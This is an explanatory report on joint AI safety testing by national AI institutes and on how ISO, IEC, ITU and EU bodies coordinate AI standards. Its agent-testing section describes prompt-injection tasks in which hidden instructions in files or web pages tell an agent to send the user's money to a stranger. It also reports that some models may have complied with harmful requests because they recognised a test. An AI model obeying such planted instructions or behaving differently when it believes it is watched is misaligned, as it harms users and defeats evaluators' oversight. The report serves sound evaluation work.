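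The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The English set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, mostly with machine help and a native speaker's check. Singapore ran all the prompts, and a third AI model graded each reply as acceptable or unacceptable. People at the member institutes then graded the replies again, and the reported scores were based on their grades.

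On average, people found 85.1 per cent of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time. On privacy, however, the English replies were worse than those in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

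The AI grader and the human graders disagreed on more than 5 per cent of replies in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9 per cent), Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). The most common disagreement was over replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the AI grader accepted because of the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it would do for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needs and recommended legal advice. The AI grader rated this acceptable, but the human grader thought the amount of detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

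If two graders disagree on 18.9 per cent of replies, their overall scores can differ by up to 18.9 points, which happens when the same grader gives the higher mark in every disagreement. A model that scored 95 per cent with the AI grader in Japanese could therefore score as little as 76.1 per cent with human graders, below the imagined 90 per cent pass mark.

Human grading is imperfect too. Most languages had only a few graders, and some graders changed their minds when they reread a prompt. Law and culture also affected the verdicts. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the replies by Canadian law and the situation of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts meant to test harmful use no longer did. Two countries that use the same language and test set can therefore grade the same reply differently because their laws differ.

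Singapore ran the main tests and wrote the instructions for the graders. This kept the procedure uniform but removed most of the opportunities to find differences between laboratories. Finding such differences had been the pilot's most useful result. Only Japan and Australia repeated part of the test independently, in Japanese and Mandarin, with slightly different computing set-ups.

### Agents

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as email or a code editor, to complete a task in several steps. The same nine members tested agents in July 2025, in two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

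Singapore's strand had 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that no real money or data moved. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Some were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. Others had no harmful purpose but were risky or vague, such as sending information to a contact when two contacts have the same name.

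The larger of the two models passed between about 33 and 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of 46. The smaller one passed between about 14 and 35 per cent, with a mean of 23. These rates measure more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't work the tools on a vague one. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks ended in an execution failure, so a more capable agent could raise its pass rate without becoming more cautious.

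Some agents also noticed that the set-up was artificial. One model created a fake identity as instructed and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. A model that would refuse the same request in real life may have complied because it recognised a test, so a failure here doesn't always predict real behaviour.

Grading was harder than in the language test. Two AI graders assessed each agent's full record of steps. One disagreed with people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent, depending on the language. They were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. One task told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the AI graders classified it as harmless. Some disagreements were about the rules. If an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people recorded a failure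 for partial compliance, while some AI graders recorded a pass because the agent had not finished.

In the hacking strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, labelled E and F, on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 professional-level hacking challenges and Intercode has 79 easier tasks. The code for Cybench came from CAISI, although the United States did not take part in the exercise. The three institutes first agreed on a common baseline of ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then varied one setting at a time, with these results:

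- Higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered the success rate of Model E but hardly affected Model F. In the fraud strand, South Korea varied the temperature of another model between 0 and 1 and found no significant effect.
- Model E ran out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, so its limit looked too low. Doubling the limit barely improved its success rate.
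- Running more attempts reduced the uncertainty up to about five, and after that the gain was small.
- The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of the settings.

The score also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. If one success in ten attempts is enough, all 45 count as solved, but if the model must succeed every time, none do. The same transcripts can thus give two scores 57 percentage points apart. One success may be all an attacker needs from a hacking tool, but the stricter rule would make more sense for a medical assistant.

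### What a test requirement has to settle in advance

If a clause in a standard required a model to score at least 90 per cent on benchmark X, two competent laboratories could apply it and reach opposite verdicts about the same model. The joint tests show what else the clause would have to specify. The rules in the middle column are invented examples.

| Point left open | A rule that would settle it | Where it mattered |
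|---|---|---|
| Which copy of the model | A dated version on the developer's own service | The pilot's list of possible causes of differences |
| Reply length and reading of answers | Up to 4,000 tokens; the standard supplies the program that extracts the answer | GSM8K |
| Prompt | Four supplied examples and no tuning | SQuAD 2.0 |
| Number of attempts and how to combine them | Ten attempts; the score is the average | Intercode |
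| Grader | The AI grader agrees with people on at least 95 per cent of a sample in each language | Japanese replies; agents |
| Meaning of "harmful" | The law of the country where people will use the product | Cantonese replies |
| Margin of error | The whole confidence interval lies above the pass mark | The British and American GSM8K scores |
| Corrections | The laboratory reports every run, and a correction applies to all models it has tested | Singapore's two GSM8K scores |

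Every additional rule makes results easier to compare but may make them less informative. A fixed prompt suits some models better than others, so a poor score may reflect the prompt. Developers can train their models for a fixed set of public questions, and models that have seen the questions in training score higher than they should. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but then only laboratories with access to them can check the result. A committee has to choose between these trade-offs according to the purpose of the test.

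### The best practice document of July 2026

The members took a step towards such rules when they met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the guidance as a way to make evaluations more comparable. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who test models on behalf of others or in the public interest. It covers tests that a program or an AI model grades, mainly tests of capability, and assumes that the evaluator uses existing benchmarks.

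Under the guidance, evaluators should first define what they want to measure, then choose a benchmark that measures it and check that the benchmark is neither too easy nor likely to have been in the model's training data. They should score all models in the same way, but prompts may vary with the purpose of the test. Comparing models under the same conditions requires fixed prompts, while finding the limit of what a model can do may require a prompt suited to that model. This addresses the SQuAD disagreement by having evaluators state their purpose, without choosing between the British and American methods.

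Evaluators who adjust prompts should split the questions into three separate sets. They use two to five questions to explore, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the total to tune the prompt, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. This prevents them from tuning the prompt on the questions used for scoring. Of 500 questions, an evaluator might explore with 5, tune with 375 and report results on 120. If the model gets 90 per cent of the 120 right, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 5 points either way, compared with less than 3 points if all 500 were scored. With the wider margin, evaluators could not tell whether a model with a true score of 88 per cent meets a 90 per cent requirement. The Network says the percentages are a rule of thumb and that very large benchmarks need a smaller share for tuning.

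Much of the rest concerns record-keeping. Evaluators should keep full logs and record the model's version and provider, the settings, the prompts, the exact version of the test code and whether safeguards were on. The provider matters because some companies serve a model in a compressed form that performs worse. Replies can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, so evaluators should run several attempts per question and report the uncertainty. If an AI model grades the replies, they should check a representative sample of its grades against human ones.

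This guidance would probably have helped with Singapore's first GSM8K run. It advises evaluators to start with a small trial, read the transcripts, and investigate if their scores differ substantially from the developer's or other published results. Readers would also have known why the three SQuAD scores differed, although the guidance would not have made them agree.

The document sets no pass marks, required number of attempts or minimum agreement between human and AI graders, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of safeguards and agents, studies of how much AI helps people do harmful things, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The Network's two exercises in 2025 dealt with safeguards and agents, so the guidance leaves out most of what the members had just found difficult. The members intend to work on agents next. Singapore, Canada and France have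 each published an essay on one of the open questions from San Diego. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible except details that would help people misuse a model.

The Network's guidance draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, a document on automated benchmark tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is a part. The guidance cites an initial public draft, which was still open to revision. It takes three design principles from NIST: comparability, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. It repeatedly refers readers to NIST for more detail. Its main additions are advice for third-party evaluators and advice on capability elicitation (getting a model to perform to its full ability), which NIST calls "performance optimisation". The United States therefore shaped the members' common method, although it had run no models in the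 exercises since the pilot.

The Network's guidance is not a standard. The Network has no national bodies that vote on drafts, and almost all its advice uses "should". Some proposals would give the institutes a formal role in standardisation, but for now evaluators will use the guidance only if they find it useful or if a customer or regulator refers to it. The EU's code for general-purpose AI models could give them a reason to use it, since the code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The guidance mentions this requirement in a footnote but does not link its advice to specific provisions of the code.

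### Who writes the rules and who runs the models

The published reports show that members had very different parts in the joint exercises:

| Exercise | Ran the main tests | Ran other tests or variations | Took part without running models | Not on the participant list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | None | Other members, not named individually | Not applicable |
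| Language test, 2025 | Singapore | Australia, Japan | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, UK | United States |
| Agent test, 2025 | Singapore (fraud and leaks), UK (hacking) | Australia, EU, France, South Korea | Canada, Japan, Kenya | United States |

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, compared these roles to find out who could carry out such tests alone. They also found a record of American input to the analysis of a separate hacking strand that ran alongside the language test. Their main criticism concerns Kenya, the only African member, whose part they classify as "extractive collaboration", in which African participants supply labour, data or limited design work while institutions elsewhere control the framework and the computing resources. In their view, such participation does not enable a country to decide what counts as a safety problem,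 run the test and repeat it later.

The report on the language test largely supports this. Kenyan staff graded the Kiswahili replies and wrote the Kiswahili analysis, but Singapore wrote the grading guide, ran the models and led the overall analysis. However, Vij and colleagues report that discussions among all the institutes refined the safety definitions and led to a "not applicable" category for replies that fitted neither grade.

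"Annotation under rules set by others" is too narrow a description of Kenya's role in the agent test. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, built the tools to go with them, and helped analyse the hacking results. Adan and colleagues credit Kenya for this and note that France was the only other member outside the leading pair to contribute new tasks. But Kenya's ten tasks were a small part of the 156, and Singapore ran and scored them under its own framework. Others therefore set the rules in both exercises, but Kenya's role was limited to annotation only in the first.

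Kenya's lower income does not fully explain its role, since Canada, a rich country, also has no record of running models in any of the three exercises. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the reports whether the two countries chose their roles or had no alternative, and that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants' work.

They also point out that the AI graders in the agent test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, languages whose speakers had little control over the grading tools. In the language test, however, Kiswahili was among the four languages in which people and the AI grader disagreed on 5 per cent of replies or fewer. The worst result was in Japanese, although Japan had run its own tests. Neither exercise shows that a country's influence over the tools determines how well they work in its language.

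Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one strand, including its scoring. This would make joint exercises harder to organise and might produce more discrepancies, but discrepancies are useful when the purpose is to improve the method. If Kenya or Canada had run the same tests independently, the members would have had another chance to catch an error like Singapore's.

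### Access to the newest models

Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 all have open weights, so the institutes could test them without anyone's permission. Many of the most capable models are closed, and an institute needs the developer's agreement to test one before release. UK AISI has voluntary agreements with the major developers. In September 2026 it became clear that these agreements also depended on the US government.

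Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting UK AISI test it first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. But UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

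On 24 September Reuters reported a wider restriction, in a story CNA published as *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Citing Politico, it said the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. The stated aim was to make sure the systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government played down the effect and stressed that it was working closely with Washington.

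The restriction did not last long. Reuters, citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). On the same day, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Narayan did not promise that the access would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

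The dispute arose even though the United States and the UK both belong to the Network, which the UK coordinates. If only American institutes could test a new model before its release, other governments would have to rely on American results or wait for the public version. They would also lose the kind of check that worked in the pilot, where three institutes tested the same model and Singapore could correct its score before anyone relied on it.

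## How ISO, IEC and ITU divide the work on AI and try to avoid duplication

The Network's guidance on testing models has no formal status, so a regulator that needs a recognised test method has to get it from a standards body. Several of these bodies could write methods on the same subject. ISO and IEC share an AI committee, SC 42, and eight study groups in ITU-T, the part of ITU that writes standards, have AI projects. IEEE, ETSI and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, also work on AI.

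### What each body covers

ISO defines SC 42's scope as "standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence". It leads the AI work of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, and advises other ISO and IEC committees that use AI in their own fields. The scope excludes no sector or type of AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) describes a programme that ranges from basic concepts and data to governance, testing and the ethical and social effects of AI.

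The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members, 6 published standards and 22 under development. By mid-2026 ISO was linking 59 of the committee's standards to the UN's development goals. A reseller's catalogue, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, lists only 45 published standards, but ISO's figure may include drafts or revised editions. Current projects include a report on AI in health informatics. In February 2026 members began voting on a proposed standard for assessing whether an AI system works correctly (ISO, 2026).

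Wael Diab, who has chaired SC 42 since ISO and IEC created it in 2017, presents its standards as a general base on which industry committees build their own. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, applies to any organisation that uses AI, while a committee for medical devices or cars can add what its sector needs.

ITU's mandate on AI appears narrower, since the title of its *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2022) ties AI to telecommunications and information and communication technologies. At the ITU conference in Doha in November 2026, member states again linked their support for AI standards to making these technologies more efficient and resilient, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). But this link excludes very little, because nearly every AI system runs on computers and networks.

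By the count in ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), ITU has more than 470 AI standards and related publications, published or in development. Two of the eight study groups mostly stay close to telecommunications: SG2 works on using AI to run networks, and SG12 on predicting call and speech quality. The other six work on subjects that ISO or IEC committees could also claim, judging by those committees' titles and projects:

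| ITU-T study group | AI work | ISO or IEC committee with a claim to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| SG5, environment | Assessing the environmental impact of AI systems | SC 42, which has published a report on it |
| SG11, signalling and testing | Monitoring AI and measuring its performance | SC 42, which covers testing |
| SG13, future networks | AI in the cloud and in networks, communication between AI agents | SC 38, cloud computing; SC 6, telecommunications |
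| SG17, security | AI security and the identity of AI agents | SC 27, information security |
| SG20, smart cities | AI for cities and communities | ISO/TC 268, sustainable cities |
| SG21, multimedia | AI image compression, and robots and other "embodied" AI | SC 29, image coding; ISO/TC 299, robotics |

Two recent ITU standards, which ITU calls Recommendations, show the range of its work on AI. Recommendation Q.4081 covers monitoring AI that manages traffic and detects faults in telecom networks (CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks*), a subject few would dispute belongs to ITU. Another Recommendation sets out how to assess foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* lists accuracy, reliability, security and real-world applicability among the criteria. None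 of these is specific to telecommunications, and SC 42 could write a standard with the same criteria.

IEEE has an AI standards committee in its Computer Society and a series of standards on ethical design that covers bias and transparency. SC 42 also has projects on both topics. ETSI's main AI committee deals with security. The IETF covers a small part of the field, with one working group developing a way for websites to state whether AI developers may use their content. Anyone can take part in the IETF as an individual.

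### Why nobody can order another body to stop

ISO, IEC and ITU are separate organisations with their own members, and no higher authority settles disputes between them. A country can support competing projects because different bodies may represent it in each organisation. For instance, the US State Department leads the American delegation to ITU, while the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, casts the US vote in ISO.

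ITU-T has a similar problem internally. It names a lead study group for some subjects that several groups share, but the lead group only coordinates. Its advisory group, TSAG, confirmed in January 2026 that the lead has no authority over the others and that each group can write Recommendations within its own scope. According to ITU's *Draft report of the meeting of WP2/TSAG* (2026), members considered making SG17 the lead group for trust, but SG20 objected and they could not agree. If the chairs cannot settle a dispute, a working party of TSAG takes it up.

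ITU-T also has a coordination group for AI, which SG13 started in 2022 for machine learning. Since January 2026 it has covered all of AI and reported directly to TSAG (ITU's *Joint Coordination Activity on Artificial Intelligence (JCA-AI)*). Its two-year term began in May 2025. The January meeting that made these changes also told several other coordination groups to hand their work to study groups, and the United States asked TSAG to advise against creating any more. The AI group's August meeting was a 90-minute online session, according to ITU's *Invitation to the 11th meeting of the Joint Coordination Activity* (2026).

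### Joint committees

A joint committee is the strongest way to avoid duplication because a single body handles the subject. Countries send their proposals to JTC 1 or SC 42, and ISO and IEC publish the resulting standards together, so neither needs to write its own version.

The boards of ISO and IEC can move projects between their committees. In January 2026 they set up a joint committee on digital product passports, which are electronic records of a product's origin and materials. They also decided that a related proposal, on which members of another ISO committee were voting, would move to the new committee if it passed. The boards have no authority over ITU projects, and for ITU-T their resolution only stresses the need for liaisons (ISO, 2026).

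JTC 1 can also assign subjects to its own subcommittees. At its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo, it assigned resource-efficient software to SC 39, which deals with sustainability and data centres. SC 39 plans to work with experts from SC 7 (software engineering) and SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026)). Without JTC 1's decision, all three subcommittees could have claimed the subject.

When a subject belongs to two committees, they can form a joint working group. SC 42 has joint groups with SC 7 on testing, with an IEC committee on functional safety, and with ISO's committees on language, health informatics and conformity assessment (CASCO). The experts in each group write a single draft, so disagreements have to come up before publication.

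A joint committee cannot cover every use of AI. ISO's February 2026 list of new projects included standards for AI that analyses dental X-rays, AI in road vehicles and the use of AI in IT service management, all from committees other than SC 42. These projects fit Diab's plan as long as the committees build on SC 42's general standards. SC 42 can advise them to do so, but only the boards above it could require it.

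### Liaisons

Organisations outside a committee usually work with it through a liaison. SC 42 has 26 liaison organisations in Category A, up from 19 in November 2024. They include ITU, IEEE, ETSI, the OECD and the World Trade Organization (WTO), but not the IETF. Category A liaisons can read the committee's documents, comment and send experts, but they cannot vote. Three more organisations take part only in working groups. More than 70 ISO and IEC committees also have access to SC 42's documents.

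Much of the exchange happens through letters called liaison statements. In February 2026 SG13 wrote to SC 38 and SC 42 about a project on observing how AI workloads behave in the cloud. The subject line recorded in ITU (2026) includes the words "initiation of new work item", so SG13 had already started the project when it wrote. SC 38 and SC 42 could still comment or propose joint work, but they would have had more influence over whether a separate ITU project was necessary if SG13 had written before deciding.

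Liaisons also depend on people having time for them. In October 2019, SC 42 created a temporary group to work with SC 27, the information security committee. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 renewed such a group at all five of its meetings from April 2021 to April 2023. Both committees belong to JTC 1, which makes cooperation easier than it is with ITU. If they still needed a special group for years, a few letters are unlikely to keep SC 42 and ITU-T aligned.

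### One text published by two bodies

ISO/IEC and ITU-T can also publish the same text. Under a shared guide, which ITU publishes as Recommendation A.23, experts from JTC 1 and an ITU-T study group either draft together or keep exchanging drafts. Each side then approves the text under its own rules and publishes it under its own number. The H.264 video format, which ISO and IEC publish as part of MPEG-4, came from a joint team of this kind. The March 2026 ITU report identifies one joint AI project with ISO/IEC, the image compression system JPEG AI.

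Joint drafting prevents duplication only if both sides approve the same text. The text has to pass two approval procedures with different voters, and a change that one side requires must go back to the other. If they fail to agree, each can publish its own version. The risk continues after publication, because a revision by one side alone would turn the shared text into two standards with different requirements.

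Image compression may be an unusually easy case for coordination, because the same file has to open on every device and companies lose money if the two bodies' texts differ. There is less pressure to agree on a standard for assessing AI models, since two assessment methods can exist side by side for years before anyone has to choose between them. ISO and IEC have separate arrangements for joint work with the European bodies, the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements.

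### The coordination group of ISO, IEC and ITU

The leaders of the three organisations meet as the World Standards Cooperation. In 2018 the organisations' technical boards added a working-level body, the Standardization Programme Coordination Group (SPCG), with up to five members from each organisation. When someone proposes a new field of work, such as a new committee, staff inform the SPCG, and its members say whether their organisations have an interest. If the SPCG broadly agrees that a subject concerns more than one organisation, it has two weeks to recommend how they should cooperate. The three boards then decide whether to follow the advice.

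A footnote in the SPCG's terms of reference, published by ITU, specifies that "recommendation" has its dictionary meaning, probably to avoid confusion with ITU Recommendations, which are standards. In ITU's *Report on SPCG's activities* (2022), the SPCG's leaders call it "only a consultative body with no decision making responsibility".

| | Total by January 2022 | Total by January 2025 | Added between the two dates |
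|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 39 | 79 | 40 |
| Of interest to more than one body | 22 | 53 | 31 |
| Recommendations | 9 | 39 | 30 |

The figures come from that report and a later one by ITU (2025), and cover all subjects, not only AI. About 56 per cent of proposals in the earlier period interested more than one body, compared with 78 per cent in the later one. Either the three organisations' fields are converging or the SPCG has become better at spotting overlaps. By January 2025 the boards had taken up 22 of the 39 recommendations. The SPCG attributes the low number partly to proposals that stalled or became part of existing committees, so it is unclear how often a board rejected the advice.

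When ITU-T proposed work on telecom networks designed around AI, the SPCG named SC 42 and SC 6 as committees to consult. After a proposal on watermarking and the authenticity of images and sound went through the same process, the bodies involved set up a joint collaboration. ITU reports that it mapped existing standards on AI-generated media, identified gaps and wrote guidance for policymakers. The bodies agreed more easily because they did this before they had competing texts to defend.

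The SPCG reviews new fields, but most duplication can arise within existing committees, one standard at a time. For individual projects, the three bodies circulate lists of new proposals. ISO's February 2026 list gave 29 April as the closing date for the vote on SC 42's project on correct functioning, so an ITU expert who read it in March could still have objected or proposed joint work. But the list mixed AI projects with proposals on watch glasses, dental brushes and traditional Chinese medicine, and each committee had to find the relevant ones itself.

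The SPCG has also tried to map existing work. A pilot project on AI, described in the 2022 report, identified three main groups (SC 42, SG13 and SG16, which has since become part of SG21) and another 21 with a specialised or secondary interest. The SPCG planned a round table with the leaders of the main groups. In the report, it also responded to complaints from the chair of SG20 that it had not shared its mapping with the study groups and was not transparent enough. The chair also objected to a presentation slide that said standards must not conflict or duplicate one another, because this went beyond the SPCG's agreed purpose. The SPCG promised to bring its wording into line with its mandate.

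The dispute over the slide arose from a disagreement about what coordination is for. According to principles reproduced in ITU's *Governance and expected deliverables of TSAG Representatives to the SPCG* (2025), some overlap and duplication may be appropriate if the bodies plan it, but they should avoid conflicting requirements. By this standard, two similar documents are acceptable as long as a company can follow both, though the company still has to buy, read and compare them.

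### The AI Standards Exchange Database

ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE launched the AI Standards Exchange Database at ITU's AI for Good summit in July 2025, partly in response to the UN General Assembly's call for standards organisations to cooperate. It held more than 700 standards and technical reports at launch and more than 800 by March 2026. It also includes IETF documents, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. Each body supplies its own entries, and a steering committee of the participating bodies is supposed to oversee the database.

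Users can search the database by keyword and filter by industry, type of use or standards body. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a search for AI in health returned three IEEE standards. The database also covers standards under development, which helps avoid duplication because a committee can still change a draft. Before the database launched, someone planning a new standard had to search several catalogues.

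The database shows that two documents cover the same subject, but not whether their requirements agree. A search for "robustness" might return an ISO/IEC standard, an ITU Recommendation and an IEEE standard. A company would have to read all three to find out whether one set of tests would satisfy them, and ISO, IEC and IEEE charge for most of their standards. An entry also does not stop anyone from starting a similar project. According to Digital Watch's account of the launch, preventing duplication needs additional work.

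At the launch, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the number of standards often confused governments and industries, and that some might overlap. He proposed that the bodies meet regularly to discuss how their standards work in practice and reduce overlap. The bodies can use the database to set the agenda for such meetings. By itself, the database mainly makes standards easier to find and does little to limit their number.

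### The Seoul Statement and what followed

ITU, ISO and IEC held their first International AI Standards Summit in New Delhi in October 2024 and the second in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. On the opening day in Seoul they issued a joint statement. The text, reproduced in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), contains four commitments:

1. to take account in their standards of how AI interacts with people, organisations, the environment and society
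2. to improve their understanding of how international standards and human rights affect each other
3. to strengthen an inclusive community that develops and applies AI standards
4. to work with companies and governments on training and other capacity building.

None of the four commitments covers how the three organisations divide their work. The text does not mention overlap, joint projects or shared drafts, and it sets no deadlines. Each organisation could carry out all four without consulting the other two. The word "collaborative" describes how standards bodies involve different participants, and the fourth commitment is about cooperation between the public and private sectors.

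The publicity gave a different impression. ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards* says the bodies "pledged to cooperate on standards" for AI. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) refers to "complementary mandates", a phrase that does not appear in the statement. techUK (2025), a trade association for British technology companies, saw the summit as a clear signal of growing interest in convergence. The joint signature shows goodwill, and the first two commitments could influence the content of standards, but the statement does not promise companies fewer overlapping documents.

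The division of labour showed little sign of changing the following year. ISO and IEC created their joint committee on product passports without ITU, and ITU-T's advisory group adopted a new work programme on AI security under SG17. ITU ran an International AI Standards Track at AI for Good in July (ITU's *International AI Standards Track during the AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (2026)). The Doha conference in November expressed general support for AI standards, but IT-Online's summary of its priorities does not mention sharing the work with ISO and IEC.

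There was some practical cooperation on AI and the environment, which both SC 42 and SG5 cover. At a working session on 4 December 2025, the day after the Seoul summit ended, standards organisations updated a shared document that the Sustainable AI Coalition (2026) published for the New Delhi AI summit. Its contributors included people from ISO and SG5. The first version dated from the Paris summit in February 2025, so this cooperation did not result from the Seoul Statement.

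### The trade rule on international standards

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules give governments a reason to prefer a single international standard. Under these rules, countries should base their technical regulations, which are binding rules about a product's characteristics or how companies make it, on international standards that exist or are nearly complete, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, if a regulation follows an international standard and pursues certain recognised aims, such as safety, other countries must presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade unless they can prove otherwise.

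A dispute about sardines shows how the rule can work. The EU reserved the name "sardines" for one species, while the international food standard also allowed others, with a qualification such as "Pacific sardines". Peru, which exported one of the other species, complained. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have based its regulation on the international standard, which was good enough to protect consumers from confusion. But it also held that the complaining country must prove that the standard would be effective and appropriate.

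That burden would be heavier for AI. Suppose a country set a maximum error rate for software that ranks job applicants, and an exporter argued that the country should have used ISO/IEC 42001 instead. The exporter would have to show that this management system standard, which sets no error limits, could protect applicants just as well, and would probably lose.

The rule also gives no international body priority over another. The agreement doesn't list approved bodies, though a WTO committee adopted principles in 2000 under which international bodies should be open and avoid duplicating one another's work. In a dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the Appellate Body decided in 2012 that a body not open to all WTO members could not produce an international standard under the agreement. ISO, IEC and ITU would have a good case that they are open enough. If SC 42 and ITU-T published different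 methods for testing the same kind of AI, one country could base its regulation on the ISO/IEC text and another on ITU's, and both could claim to comply with the rule.

The agreement is also limited in scope and enforcement. It applies to goods, so it covers a robot or a medical device with AI inside more clearly than a chatbot offered as an online service. Enforcement has been weak because the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing country can appeal and leave the case unresolved.

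### Which devices prevent duplication

A coordination arrangement prevents duplication if it puts one group in charge of the text or gives someone the authority to end a duplicate project. Only joint committees and identical texts do this, and only for the organisations that take part. Other arrangements provide information or incentives, which help when the organisations already want to cooperate.

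| Device | What goes in | What comes out | Effect on a competing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint committee | Proposals from countries | One text for ISO and IEC | Prevents it within the committee's field, but has no power over ITU |
| Identical text | A draft that two bodies write together | One text under two numbers | Prevents it while both bodies accept the same changes |
| Liaison | Drafts and letters | Comments without a vote | Reveals it, sometimes after work has begun |
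| SPCG | Proposals for new fields of work | Advice to three boards | Reveals it early; the boards decide what to do |
| Database | Entries from each standards body | A searchable list | Reveals it to anyone who searches |
| Summit | Discussion among leaders | A joint statement | No direct effect |
| WTO rule | Published or nearly finished international standards | Legal protection for regulations that use them | Discourages separate national rules, but allows two international texts |

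Physical AI, which controls robots and other machines, will test these arrangements. On 22 January 2026 a JTC 1 workshop with 125 participants concluded that the subject needed immediate standardisation work within JTC 1 (ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026)). ITU-T's SG21 meanwhile set up a focus group on embodied AI, a closely related subject. On 7 May the focus group invited 28 committees and groups to take part, including SC 42, ISO's robotics committee, two IEEE committees, the SPCG and the JTC 1 group that had hosted the January workshop (ITU (2026)).

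Each side therefore had a chance to learn of the other's plans before either had written a standard. Focus groups do preparatory work for standards but do not adopt them, so JTC 1 and ITU-T can still agree on a joint project. They could model it on JPEG AI, which SG21 already develops with ISO and IEC. If they go ahead separately, neither can make the other stop, although the liaison letters will show that both knew about the overlap.

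## Why the European Union writes its own AI standards

CEN and CENELEC have had their own AI committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), since June 2021, even though SC 42 covers AI in general and most of their national bodies also vote in ISO. The main reason is the EU's AI Act, which gives certain European standards a legal effect that no ISO or IEC text has on its own. A standard can have this effect only for the requirements it covers, and the existing international standards leave out much of what the Act requires.

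### From the Commission's request to presumption of conformity

Since 1985 the EU has confined many product laws to essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards. The AI Act applies this method to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, and systems that are part of products already regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. For example, the Act requires the provider, the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but it sets no figure or test.

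The European Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, in which it names the articles that need standards and sets a deadline. CEN and CENELEC can accept or refuse. If they accept, JTC 21 writes the drafts, and national bodies comment and vote on them. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work as observers. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said these officials explain the law to the experts but do not draft or vote.

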